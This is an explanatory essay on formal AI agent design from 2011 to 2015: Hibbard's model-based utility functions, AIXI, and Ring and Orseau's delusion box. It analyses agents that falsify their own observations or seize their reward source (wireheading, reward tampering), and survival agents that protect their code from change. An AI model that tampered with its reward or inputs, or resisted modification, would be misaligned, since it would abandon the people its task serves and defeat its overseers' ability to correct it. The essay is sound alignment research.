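# Model-based utility functions and the formal design of ethical AI, 2011–2015

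## What kind of agent are these proposals about?

A model-based utility function gives an artificial agent a goal by scoring situations using the model of the world that the agent has learned. More ordinary goals score the agent's observations directly. Bill Hibbard, of the Space Science and Engineering Center at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, set out the idea in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) and built on it in a book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He was responding to papers from 2011 about learning agents whose goals depend only on what they observe. Several kinds of these agents would falsify their own observations to get a higher score if they had a hypothetical device called the delusion box.

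The agents in this literature are mathematical definitions, and nobody has fully implemented one. Each definition includes a record of past events, a way of predicting future ones, a rule for scoring outcomes, and a procedure for picking the action expected to score best. Hibbard mainly changes the scoring rule.

### Histories and unknown programs

The agent and its environment take turns at a series of time steps. At each step the agent sends an action and receives an observation, each from a finite set. The history, written h, is the record of all actions and observations up to a given time, and it is the only information available to the agent.

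For example, an agent in charge of a water tank can run the pump or repair it, and its only observation is a gauge that reads "full" or "low". After three steps, its history might be (run, full, run, low, repair, low).

The agent does not know at first how the tank behaves. The framework treats the environment as a computer program that takes in actions and puts out observations, and the agent is uncertain which program it is. Marcus Hutter, whose work underlies all of these papers, took the method for handling that uncertainty from Ray Solomonoff's research on predicting sequences in the 1960s. Before any evidence comes in, each program q gets a weight, called its prior probability, of 2^−|q|, where |q| is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1024, and every extra bit halves the weight. Hibbard traces the rule to Occam's maxim to favour the simplest explanation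 and Epicurus's maxim to keep every explanation that fits.

As the history grows, the agent discards each program that would have answered the same actions with different observations. The survivors predict the next observation, each in proportion to its weight. Suppose three programs survive, of 10, 12 and 12 bits. Their weights stand in the ratio 4 to 1 to 1. If the shortest predicts "full" and the other two predict "low", the agent puts the probability of "full" at 4/6, or two thirds. In symbols, ρ(h) is the sum of the weights of all programs that reproduce h, and the probability of observation o after history h and action a is

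ρ(o | ha) = ρ(hao) / Σ ρ(hao′)

where the sum runs over every possible observation o′, and hao means the history h with a and o added at the end.

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, so a program is simple only relative to some reference computer. Hutter and Shane Legg had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by averaging its performance over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Hibbard showed in 2009 that whoever chooses the reference computer can make that average depend almost entirely on any single environment.

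### How the agent picks an action

The utility function, u, gives each history a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies future utility by a discount γ, also between 0 and 1, so the total stays finite however far ahead the agent looks. If γ is 0.9, for instance, the total cannot exceed 10.

Two equations, applied in alternation, then give the value v of any history and of any action that might follow it:

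v(h) = u(h) + γ × (the largest v(ha) over all actions a)

v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) × v(hao), summed over all observations o

The first covers the agent's own move, where it can choose the best option, and the second covers the environment's reply, where the agent can only average over the possibilities. Hibbard compares the procedure to looking ahead in chess. The agent takes the action with the largest v(ha).

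The agent faces a two-step decision about the tank. Utility is 1 when the gauge has just read "full" and 0 when it has just read "low", γ is 0.9, and the task ends after the second reading. The agent has learned these probabilities. Running the ageing pump gives "full" with probability 0.6. Repairing the pump means switching it off, and the water left in the tank then gives "full" with probability 0.3. After a repair, running the pump gives "full" with probability 0.9. Without a repair, running it a second time gives "full" with probability 0.6 if the first reading was "full" and 0.2 if it was "low".

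| First action | First reading | Probability | Best second action | Value of the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Full | 0.6 | Run (0.6) | 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.54 |
| Run | Low | 0.4 | Repair (0.3) | 0 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| Repair | Full | 0.3 | Run (0.9) | 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81 |
| Repair | Low | 0.7 | Run (0.9) | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

Running first is worth 0.6 × 1.54 + 0.4 × 0.27, or 1.032. Repairing first is worth 0.3 × 1.81 + 0.7 × 0.81, or 1.110. The agent therefore repairs the pump, although running it is twice as likely to produce a good reading straight away. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, the two values become 0.84 and 0.75, so the agent runs the pump instead. Its choice changes at a γ of about 0.71.

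The papers weight the future differently. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give their reward-driven agent a fixed horizon and weight every step within it equally. Hibbard's journal paper allows any set of weights with a finite sum, and his book uses the geometric discount shown here.

### AIXI, the agent that maximises reward

Hutter's agent, AIXI, is a special case of this scheme. Its prior is the 2^−|q| rule. Each of its observations has two parts, an ordinary observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the utility of a history is the latest reward. Like the tank agent, AIXI therefore has an observation-based utility function, which depends only on what arrives through the sensors.

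No computer could run AIXI, because the agent would have to find all the programs that reproduce its history, and that search would never end. Some of the programs it tries would still be running, and Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually halt.

Theorists study AIXI anyway because it marks a limit. Ring and Orseau point out that only an uncomputable agent is guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, which makes it useful for reasoning about the best that computable agents could achieve. AIXI is also useful for studying goals, because if it does something its designers would hate, a shortage of computing power can't be the cause, and the goal becomes suspect. But AIXI would not necessarily be competent at everyday tasks. It starts with no knowledge of roads, and Hibbard remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car it drove.

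Hibbard kept Hutter's approach to learning but dropped the reward. He argues that a reward cannot express a designer's ethical preferences because it comes from the environment, but that an agent can learn about the world in Hutter's way while pursuing any utility function.

He also replaced the infinite collection of programs with a single one. His environment model is the program q that maximizes P(h | q) × 2^−|q|, where P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in h, given the actions. These programs have a fixed limit on memory and can make random choices. The formula trades accuracy against length. A 10-bit program that gives the observed history a probability of 1/8 scores 2^−13, which is higher than the 2^−14 scored by a 14-bit program that reproduces the history with certainty. Hibbard wrote in the journal paper that he knew of no algorithm for finding the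 best program, but he soon supplied one in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. One candidate is always a program that just lists the observations. If that program is n bits long, it scores 2^−n, and no longer program can do better, so the agent need only check the finite number of shorter ones. The check takes time exponential in the length of the history, so the algorithm shows only that the best program can be found in principle.

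### Hidden state

A useful model of the tank has to include things the gauge never shows. A simple way to write such a model is as a Markov decision process, which lists the states the world can be in and gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action. When the agent sees only part of the state, it must infer the rest. Choosing which states to include is hard. Hutter's 2009 paper *Feature Reinforcement Learning* called it an art that takes designers considerable effort, and set out to automate it.

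The list also grows quickly. A world described by 20 yes-or-no facts has over a million states. A dynamic Bayesian network avoids the list by keeping the facts as separate variables, each of which depends on only a few others at the previous step. Suppose the pump now runs by itself and the agent only decides whether to repair it. Three variables might then describe the tank's world:

- **Weather.** Dry or normal. Whichever holds now persists to the next step with probability 0.9.
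- **Pump.** Sound or broken. A sound pump stays sound with probability 0.95. A broken one stays broken unless the agent repairs it, which works nine times in ten.
- **Tank.** Full or low. If the pump is sound, the tank is full at the next step with probability 0.9 in normal weather and 0.5 in dry weather. If the pump is broken the probability is 0.1, whatever the weather.

Three two-valued variables make eight states, so a full table of transitions has 64 entries for each action. The network needs eight entries: two for the weather, two for the pump and four for the tank.

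The gauge shows only the tank. Suppose the agent knows that the weather is normal, assigns a probability of 0.2 to the pump being broken, and then sees the gauge read "low". A broken pump would cause that reading with probability 0.9 and a working one with probability 0.1, so the probability that the pump is broken rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. In dry weather, the same reading would have raised it only to about 0.31. The agent never sees the pump, but its model includes the probability that the pump is broken, and a designer could in principle define a goal on that variable.

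Hibbard thinks finite models of this kind are enough for any agent that people will build, because the universe appears to be finite. He relies on a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that the observable universe can hold no more than about 10^120 bits. In the book he prefers programs in an ordinary programming language to networks written as tables, since a rule that applies in many places can be written just once in a program.

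### Who was writing, and why in equations

Hibbard's first proposals were in prose. His column *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), in the magazine *Computer Graphics*, summarised the draft of a book published under the same title in 2002. *Open Source AI* (2008) called for legal and economic changes and for open designs that many people could search for errors. *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (2008) proposed that super-intelligent machines should first learn to recognise humans and their emotions, and should keep relearning this. In 2012 Hibbard cited that proposal as a precedent for defining a goal on a learned model.

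Hutter's 2005 book on universal AI gave these writers a common language. Hibbard reviewed the earlier literature on the ethics of AI, including his own work, and judged much of it "closely reasoned but not mathematical". A 2005 symposium on machine ethics included mathematical papers, but nearly all of them concerned systems that reason by logic rather than systems that learn.

Rules stated in words can fail to settle what a robot should do. Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let a human come to harm. Hibbard imagines a robot watching a gunman aim at a victim, where either shooting the gunman or holding fire may break the law. He gives each of nine outcomes a value, from 0 if both people die to 1 if neither is hurt, multiplies it by the robot's estimate of the outcome's probability, and sums the results for each choice. Shooting the gunman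 comes to 0.764 and holding fire to 0.36, so the robot can decide. The figures are invented, though, and the ethical difficulty now lies in choosing them. Hibbard argues more generally that a utility function can express any set of preferences that ranks every pair of outcomes and is never circular.

His other reason concerns learning. Engineers can plan a self-driving car's responses case by case because the car's model of the street is a small part of what they know themselves. They could not do this for a system that had taught itself a model of society too large for any person to follow. They would have to fix its goal in general terms beforehand, and equations let them work out some of the consequences before building it. The equations have not always led to proofs. Ring and Orseau label their results "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems, and Hibbard concedes that his 2012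 case against self-delusion rests on examples.

Three papers at the AGI-11 conference in August 2011 applied Hutter's mathematics to the question of whether agents would do what their designers intended. Orseau and Ring's *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* considered agents that can rewrite their own code, and a companion paper by the same two authors introduced the delusion box. In *Learning What to Value*, Daniel Dewey argued that the goal of maximising expected reward does not match human goals. Hibbard submitted *Model-based Utility Functions* on 1 September, less than four weeks after the conference, and the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* accepted it in April 2012. His *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, also from 2012, made a first attempt at deriving a utility function from human values. His book extends that attempt. It circulated as a draft from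 2014, and the first edition appeared on 17 November 2015.

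## Why would an agent that values its observations deceive itself?

In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, tried to put an electrode into a part of a rat's mid-brain that controls sleep, but it landed in a nerve pathway elsewhere. The rat was free to roam a large box. It received a mild shock to the brain whenever it went to one corner, and it kept going back. By the next day the experimenters could steer it to almost any spot in the box by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction.

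*James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) quotes Olds's account of the tests that followed. The experimenters withheld food from the rat for 24 hours, put it in a T-shaped runway with mash at the end of both arms, and stimulated its brain at a point halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point, stopped there every time, and never reached the food. Another animal had a lever that delivered the current, and pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenter turned the current off after half an hour, the animal pressed the lever about seven more times and went to sleep.

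*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the discovery, and the term "wireheading" comes from these rats. Their behaviour alone doesn't show that they enjoyed the current. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes thirty years of animal studies that separate wanting a reward from liking it. The comparison with machines depends only on the behaviour, in which an animal with direct access to a signal gave up the food that would normally have produced it.

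AIXI, Hutter's reward-maximising agent, has a counterpart to the lever. Suppose its programmers press a button to reward it whenever it does something they like, hoping it will work out what they want. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that taking control of the button is an even better way to get reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made this argument informally before 2011.

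Hutter was less sure. In his 2005 book he wrote that AIXI might hack its own reward feedback, but thought it would probably resist, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long run. He compared this to the way most people avoid hard drugs. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he still listed whether AIXI would manipulate a teacher for extra reward among the questions whose answers probably depend on its upbringing.

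### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau turned the informal argument into a mathematical one. They begin with a robot whose designer wants it to explore. If the designer rewards it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, the robot will soon discover that driving in circles earns the most. A better reward could fix this behavior. The delusion box represents a more general problem, in which the agent can interfere with the signal itself.

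The environment has two parts. The inner environment is the world as the designer thinks of it, including the tank, the pump and the weather. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent, and runs a small program, d, that turns each real observation into the one the agent receives. At the start, d leaves observations unchanged.

The agent chooses the box's program as part of each action, written (d, aᵉ), where d is the program and aᵉ is an ordinary action in the inner environment. The agent in charge of the water tank might send "pass the reading through" with "repair the pump", or "report full" with any ordinary action.

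The second option is worth much more. In the two-step decision described earlier, the best honest plan was worth 1.110. An agent that knows about the box can see "full" twice, which is worth 1 + 0.9, or 1.9. It gets that value whether it runs the pump or repairs it, so it has no reason to prefer either, and the state of the tank no longer affects its calculation.

Ring and Orseau use the box to represent any way an agent could alter its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. They note that even a Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change beneficial, would use the box.

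### Four agents

How the box appeals to an agent depends on the agent's goal, so Ring and Orseau considered four agents. All four learn about the world and choose actions using AIXI's method, and differ only in how they score a history and which future steps they count.

| Agent | Utility of a history | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | Every step up to a fixed horizon, equally |
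| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | All later steps, each worth half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 when the agent predicts its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | Every step up to a fixed horizon, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs that reproduce the history | A single step, a fixed distance ahead |

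The reinforcement learner's reward is part of its observation, so it can program the box to deliver a reward of 1 at every step. Whether it does so depends on whether it is confident enough that the box exists. Ring and Orseau compare the value per step of using the box and not using it, where P is the probability the agent assigns to the box existing and r̄ is the average reward it expects to earn without the box.

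Using the box is worth at least P, because the agent gets 1 at every step if the box exists and can't get less than 0 if it doesn't. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, because the agent earns r̄ if the box exists and can't earn more than 1 if it doesn't. The agent must therefore use the box once

P > P × r̄ + 1 − P

Collecting the terms in P gives P × (2 − r̄) > 1, or

P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

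If honest work earns an average of 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If it earns 0.9, the threshold rises to 1/1.1, or about 0.91, because an agent that does well honestly has less to gain from deceiving itself and needs to be surer before it does.

These figures are upper limits because the derivation assumes the worst case for using the box, in which the agent earns nothing for trying a box that doesn't exist and a perfect score for honest work in a world without one. If honest work instead earns r̄ in either kind of world, the box is worth using once P exceeds r̄, which is 0.5 in one example and 0.9 in the other. If the agent also loses no reward by trying the box in a world without one, any probability above zero is enough, provided that r̄ is below 1.

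**The goal-seeker** can use the box to reach its goal sooner, because its utility function depends only on its observations. It can program the box to produce the shortest string of observations that counts as success. If the tank agent's goal is for the gauge to read "full" three times in a row, the box can show that in three steps. Without the box, reaching the goal might take eight steps if the pump is broken.

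Each step of delay halves the value of success. The box is therefore worth at least P × 2^−3, and honest work at most 2^−8. The agent uses the box if P exceeds 2^−5, or about 3 per cent. If the honest route were as short as the one through the box, the threshold would be 1 and the agent would have no reason, on this argument, to cheat. For most goals worth giving a machine, the honest route is much longer, and each extra step halves the threshold.

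The prediction-seeking agent has no preference between "full" and "low" as long as it knows which is coming. It can program the box to report "low" forever and then always predict the report correctly.

Ring and Orseau also explain why the agent would find the box before it had learned to predict the real world. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining programs by weight, so learning a particular environment takes roughly as many errors as there are bits in its program. If the true environment's program is 1,000 bits long, and all the environments with a delusion box have a combined prior weight of 2^−50, the agent would make about 1,000 errors in settling on the true environment but only about 50 in becoming confident that it is in some environment with a box. At that point it can stop learning. The order doesn't depend on these numbers, because the whole group always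 has more weight than any one member.

**The knowledge-seeker.** The last agent gains by ruling programs out, and ρ(h) measures how much weight is left. (Its utility is negative, but adding 1 would bring it into the usual range without changing any decision.)

In the earlier example, three programs survive with weights in the ratio 4 to 1 to 1, and only the heaviest predicts "full". If the agent looks at the gauge, 4 of the 6 units of weight will remain with probability two thirds, and 2 units with probability one third, for an expected remainder of about 3.3. If all three programs include a delusion box and the agent sets it to report "full", all three predict "full" and all 6 units remain, so the agent prefers to look at the gauge, which leaves less weight on average.

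More generally, while the agent feeds itself invented observations, it can't distinguish between the many environments that contain a box, so ρ(h) can't fall below their combined weight. Real observations can bring ρ(h) down towards the weight of the true environment alone. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not use the box consistently, though it may still try the box to see what it does. They call this agent the only one of the four to behave as designed, and suggest that it may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence.

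Hibbard disagreed about the knowledge-seeker's usefulness. It avoids deceiving itself because its utility function and its way of weighting time are both very specialised, and he wanted a method that would work for the many different goals people might give a machine. His objection seems right. A knowledge-seeker in charge of the tank would have a reason to keep its observations accurate but none to keep the town supplied with water, so it would run the pump until it broke if it expected to learn from the breakdown.

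### An agent whose code can change

The agents so far risk nothing by using the box, because nothing in their world can harm them. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau drop this assumption. The agent's program is now stored in the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it, and an infinitely fast outside processor runs whatever program is stored there. Each action gains a third part, the next version of the agent's code, and each observation includes the current code.

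They compare the original four agents with a fifth, the survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step when its code matches the original and 0 otherwise. Such an agent benefits from learning about dangers, but they argue that in some environments it will stop exploring. For example, a world might delete the agent's code for one step whenever it takes a certain action. Once the agent considers it likely enough that it is in such a world, it will never take that action again. If the real world behaves that way only at first, the agent will never discover the change.

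The reinforcement learner is also a survival agent, at least in a simplified case. Ring and Orseau allow only two programs, the original agent and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. They also assume that the agent can falsify its reward and still receive the true observation.

While its code is intact, the best reinforcement learner always sets the box to give a reward of 1. If something turns it into the simpleton, the reward is 0. The agent therefore gets full reward exactly when its code is intact, so the two utility functions agree at every step and the two agents behave identically.

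The tank agent therefore reports "full" to itself while still reading the real gauge. It will work hard to prevent overflows if one could short-circuit its hardware, but it will do nothing if the tank runs dry and only the town suffers.

Hutter guessed that AIXI, to survive, would resist hacking its reward. His reasoning assumes that the hack endangers the agent, as drugs endanger people. In Ring and Orseau's special case it doesn't, because the agent sees the world as well after the hack as before and can look after itself while receiving full reward.

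The result also depends on what the agent expects after death. The agent avoids becoming a simpleton because the simpleton earns nothing. Hutter remarked in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI would probably kill itself if it had been raised to expect maximal reward forever after death, but probably not if it expected minimal reward.

The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker face harder choices, because they would have to replace their real observations with false ones, which would blind them to threats. Ring and Orseau expect the goal-seeker either to make itself safe first, by hiding, removing the threat or negotiating, and then use the box, or to pursue its goal without the box. The prediction-seeker can live longer only by gathering information, which means making prediction errors.

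The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, since it can't choose informative actions if it loses its intelligence. But survival alone doesn't achieve its goal. Ring and Orseau make this point with a similar agent that scores 1 whenever an observation surprises it. That agent must stay intact to score, but it can stay intact and still receive observations that don't surprise it.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, later represented death without a simpleton. In Hutter's original definition of AIXI, the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1, because some programs that fit the history produce no further output. They argue that the missing probability can serve as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die.

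### How much is proved

Hibbard describes Ring and Orseau's argument as formally written but not fully proved. The inequalities for the reinforcement learner and the goal-seeker are sound, though. If the agent's estimate of P passes the threshold, using the box is the better choice.

The argument is weakest in assuming that P gets that high. The agent doesn't know at first that part of each action programs a box. It has to discover this, and Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to make P "as high as needed". Hibbard adds that exploration can bring P arbitrarily close to 1. But an agent of this type may not explore that much. The argument that a survival agent will permanently stop exploring uses a technique that Orseau had already applied to AIXI, and an AIXI that stopped early enough would never learn about the box.

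An agent might also work out that it could tamper with its reward before it had ever tried to. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers an AI that had no chance to tamper during training because people were watching it closely. The AI could later reason about where its rewards came from and realise that it could take control of the source. This makes Ring and Orseau's assumption plausible for a system that understands its own hardware, although it doesn't prove the assumption for AIXI.

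Other steps hold only for idealised agents that choose their actions with full knowledge of the true environment. These include the argument about the knowledge-seeker and the argument that the reinforcement learner is a survival agent. Ring and Orseau expect the learning versions to eventually behave the same way, but they don't show it. Later writers have sometimes dropped these qualifications. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* cites their paper for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking", as though this were an established fact.

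### What "wireheading" means

Researchers have used the word "wireheading" for several different things. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) draws an exact parallel between the rat, which presses a bar that increases its reward, and the reinforcement learner, which programs a box that increases the reward it observes. The other agents have no reward signal, so the parallel can't be exact for them. Hibbard still thought the delusion box was the natural way to extend the idea, and he also counted a goal-seeker that fakes its observations as wireheading.

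Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) wrote in *Exploratory Engineering in AI* that such agents would behave like drug addicts. Ring and Orseau had made the comparison more carefully, noting that their reinforcement learner, unlike a human drug user, keeps its ability to reason and receive information. They thought the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker were closer to the human case, since both have to blind themselves to the real world.

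Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that falsifies only its reward. Their example is a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program will try to win, and a sufficiently intelligent one will alter its sensors so that they always report 1. A judge gives an inner reward ř and the agent receives r = d(ř), where the function d represents any change the agent has made to the signal. They compare this agent to someone who would enter Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that offers the most pleasant delusions in exchange for real life. They also use "wireheading" for agents that learn what to value from evidence, since such an agent might tamper with the evidence until it supported values that were easier to satisfy.

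*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses "wireheading" more narrowly, to mean tampering with the program that computes the agent's reward or with that program's output. Most real systems compute reward with such a program, which takes in information about the state of the world and outputs a number. If people are still training the program, the agent might influence the training instead, which is called feedback tampering. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs.

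The delusion box works on both agents. AIXI receives an already computed reward, which the box overwrites. The tank agent computes its own utility from the gauge reading, so the box falsifies the reading and leaves the calculation unchanged.

The widest meaning includes the people who give the reward. The 2025 paper on superintelligent agents illustrates this with a bear cub trained with fish, which grows into a grizzly strong enough to take the fish from its trainer. Dewey similarly argued that a reward-maximising agent would alter its environment to get reward, whatever its designers intended, and Hibbard's book treats the corruption of human reward-givers as a separate danger. An agent could do any of this with accurate observations, so keeping it away from the delusion box would not prevent it.

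## How can utility be computed from a model the agent has yet to learn?

Hibbard introduces his solution with an example about his dogs, whose happiness is one of his motives. He couldn't see them as he wrote, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen, and he believed they were resting because he couldn't hear them. He judged that they were reasonably happy, using a mental model he had built from earlier observations. A delusion would make the model less accurate, so caring about the dogs gives him a reason to avoid delusions. A film also gives him false observations, but he knows it is make-believe and uses it to update his model of an invented world, which plays a different part in his motives.

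Hibbard takes this as a hint about how to design a machine, so his argument doesn't depend on whether human motivation works this way. His agent infers an environment model from its history, then computes utility from the states of that model. The difficulty is that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned anything.

### Choosing the most probable program

The agent's first step is to pick one program as its model, with the rule described earlier that trades accuracy against length. The rule comes from Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability that a program q is the right one, given the history h:

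P(q | h) = P(h | q) × 2^−|q| / P(h)

P(h) is the same for every program, so the agent can leave it out when it compares them. Hibbard writes the most probable program as λ(h).

In Hibbard's example, the agent can take action a or b and observe 0 or 1, and its history is (a, 1, a, 0, b, 1). One candidate program ignores the actions, has no internal state, and produces 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. It produces this history with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The actions add no factors because he assumes that the agent's choices are deterministic.

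A program that tosses a fair coin gives the same history a probability of 0.125. If the fair-coin program is 5 bits shorter than the biased program, its prior is 32 times as large, so the agent prefers it after three observations. If 1s keep arriving four times out of five, the biased program becomes 18 times as likely to produce the history after 15 observations, and 47 times as likely after 20. The agent changes its model when this ratio passes 32, which happens between 15 and 20 observations.

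The agent then uses λ(h) alone to predict what will happen next. Hibbard points out that this change would not stop an agent from deceiving itself, because Ring and Orseau's arguments hold however the agent arrives at its probabilities. Any protection against self-deception therefore has to come from the second step.

Choosing one program and discarding the rest in this way is known as the minimum description length (MDL) principle, because the chosen program gives the shortest encoding of the program and the data together. In *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, Hutter (2009) proved that if the true program is among a countable set of candidates, the chosen program's predictions converge to the true probabilities, even for predictions about the whole infinite future. But the agent may make many more mistakes along the way than one that keeps all the programs. Suppose every candidate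 predicts a definite sequence, and the true one is the thousandth on a list that starts with the simplest. An agent that always uses the simplest candidate that still fits the data can make up to 999 wrong predictions, while one that takes a weighted vote of all the candidates that still fit makes about 20 at most.

The single program is easier to work with than the weighted mixture, which Hutter calls "a nightmare to deal with". If all the candidates are Markov decision processes, the chosen one is too, and standard methods apply to it. A single program also gives the utility function one set of internal states to refer to, whereas a mixture has a different set for each program.

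Hutter's guarantee covers the predictions but not the program's contents. The agent may never settle on the true program, and may keep switching between programs whose predictions become indistinguishable. In his book, Hibbard notes that if a shorter program gives every history the same probability as the true program does, the agent will never choose the true one. This wouldn't matter if the agent only made predictions, but it could matter a great deal if its goal is to keep a pump working. A program might predict the gauge perfectly without containing any variable that stands for the pump.

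### Scoring the model's states

The book includes a second program, which has two internal states, s0 and s1, and starts in s0. Each row of this table gives the probabilities of the program's next state and observation:

| Current state and action | s0, observe 0 | s0, observe 1 | s1, observe 0 | s1, observe 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0, action a | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| s0, action b | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
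| s1, action a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s1, action b | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Only two sequences of states could have produced the history (a, 1, a, 0, b, 1). The program may have gone through s0, s0, s0, s1, with probability 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.024, or through s0, s1, s0, s1, with probability 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2. The probability of the history is the sum, 0.224. Dividing each figure by the sum gives the probability of each sequence given the history, about 0.11 for the first and 0.89 for the second.

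The model-based utility function uses these probabilities as weights:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z), summed over every state history z that is consistent with h

In this formula, q is the agent's environment model, z is a sequence of the model's internal states, and u_q is a rule that gives each pair of a history and a state sequence a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the score is the share of the three steps that end in s1. The first sequence then scores 1/3 and the second scores 2/3. The agent never learns which sequence occurred, so the utility of the history is the probability-weighted average of the two scores, 0.11 × 1/3 + 0.89 × 2/3, or about 0.63.

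The sum becomes much shorter when the goal depends on a single yes-or-no variable s at a single time t:

u(h) = P(s_t true | h, q) × u_q(h, s_t true) + P(s_t false | h, q) × u_q(h, s_t false)

For the agent in charge of the water tank, s could be whether the pump is sound. The utility could be 1 if the pump is sound and 0.2 if it is broken, since a broken pump still leaves some water in the tank. As before, the weather is normal and the agent initially gives the pump a 0.8 probability of being sound. If the gauge then reads "low", that probability falls to 0.31, and the utility is 0.31 × 1 + 0.69 × 0.2, or about 0.45. If the gauge reads "full", the probability rises to 0.97 and the utility to 0.98.

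When the agent plans, it considers possible longer histories and scores each one with this formula, using the model it has inferred from its real history so far. Hibbard's book makes this explicit by giving the utility function two arguments, the real history that produced the model and the possible history being scored. The designer writes a procedure that turns whatever model the agent learns into a scoring rule.

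### Why actions have to count

Suppose the tank agent can also use the delusion box to make the gauge read "full". This table compares the model-based utility function with one that gives 1 for a reading of "full" and 0 for "low":

| What the agent receives | Gauge-based utility | Probability that the pump is sound | Model-based utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real reading of "full" | 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
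| A real reading of "low" | 0 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| A "full" that it programmed itself | 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

A real "full" and a programmed "full" are the same observation, so a utility function that depends only on observations must score them equally. The history also includes the agent's actions, including the one that programmed the reading. If the agent has learned how the box works, then under its model the programmed reading gives no information about the pump, and the probability that the pump is sound stays at 0.80.

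Faking the reading therefore gains the agent nothing. Real readings are worth 0.98 with probability 0.74 and 0.45 with probability 0.26, which averages 0.84, the same as the fake. The agent loses by faking only later, when it must decide whether to repair the pump without knowing its condition. Whether that loss keeps the agent away from the box depends on its environment, and Hibbard examined the question in two toy worlds.

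Hibbard gives the same reason in general terms. If actions had no role in the utility function, the agent couldn't take its own inability to observe into account when it evaluated a plan. He also uses this point to explain why his results don't contradict Ring and Orseau's, which the journal paper describes as results about utility functions "defined only from observations". That description fits their reinforcement learner and goal-seeker, the only two agents the book applies it to, but not their prediction-seeker, which uses the box even though its score depends on what it expects to follow its own action. So the utility function must include actions, but the goal must also concern the state of the world.

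### Training before the goal takes effect

A new agent has no model, so it can't use a model-based utility function yet. But it needs some utility function to choose actions from its first step. Hibbard gives it a temporary "training utility function", which motivates it to run an algorithm for learning an environment model. At a later step, M, the agent switches to its model-based "mature utility function".

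Without such a period, the agent might never learn enough. Hutter's convergence result applies to an agent that follows a fixed policy. He warns that the policy that looks best according to the current model is often a poor choice, because it doesn't explore properly. If the tank agent never tried a repair, for example, it would never learn that repairs work nine times in ten.

Hibbard's book suggests using the utility function of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent as the training function. He had rejected that agent as a general solution because its goal was so specialised, but the specialisation is useful in an agent that is supposed to be learning. A function that rewarded correct predictions would be a bad choice because it would make the agent a prediction-seeker, which could satisfy its goal by programming the box to report "low" forever.

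A knowledge-seeker could still do harm while learning, for example by running the pump until it broke to see what would happen. The journal paper doesn't address this risk, but Hibbard's conference paper of the same year addresses it by proposing a first-stage agent that learns a model from observations and takes no actions in the world itself.

The right value of M depends on the environment. Someone who has built agents for similar environments might estimate it, or the agent could set M itself by checking how accurate its predictions have become. Hibbard expects many agents will need to keep learning after they mature. Their utility function could be a mixture of the training and model-based functions, or they could alternate between the two, perhaps according to how well the model is predicting. He doesn't say how accurate the predictions should be. Accuracy also seems an incomplete test,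 since a model that predicts the gauge well may still lack the variable the mature utility function needs.

### How much the designer must know

Hibbard considers three cases of what designers might know about an environment in advance.

If designers know the environment completely, as with chess, they can program a model of it into the agent and write the utility function in terms of that model. Everitt and Hutter, who later called Hibbard's proposal a "utility agent", would have their chess program score the position on the board instead of the reward it receives. Defining a goal on a model was already common practice for agents with a preprogrammed model, but Hibbard claimed that doing so for agents that learn their models was new.

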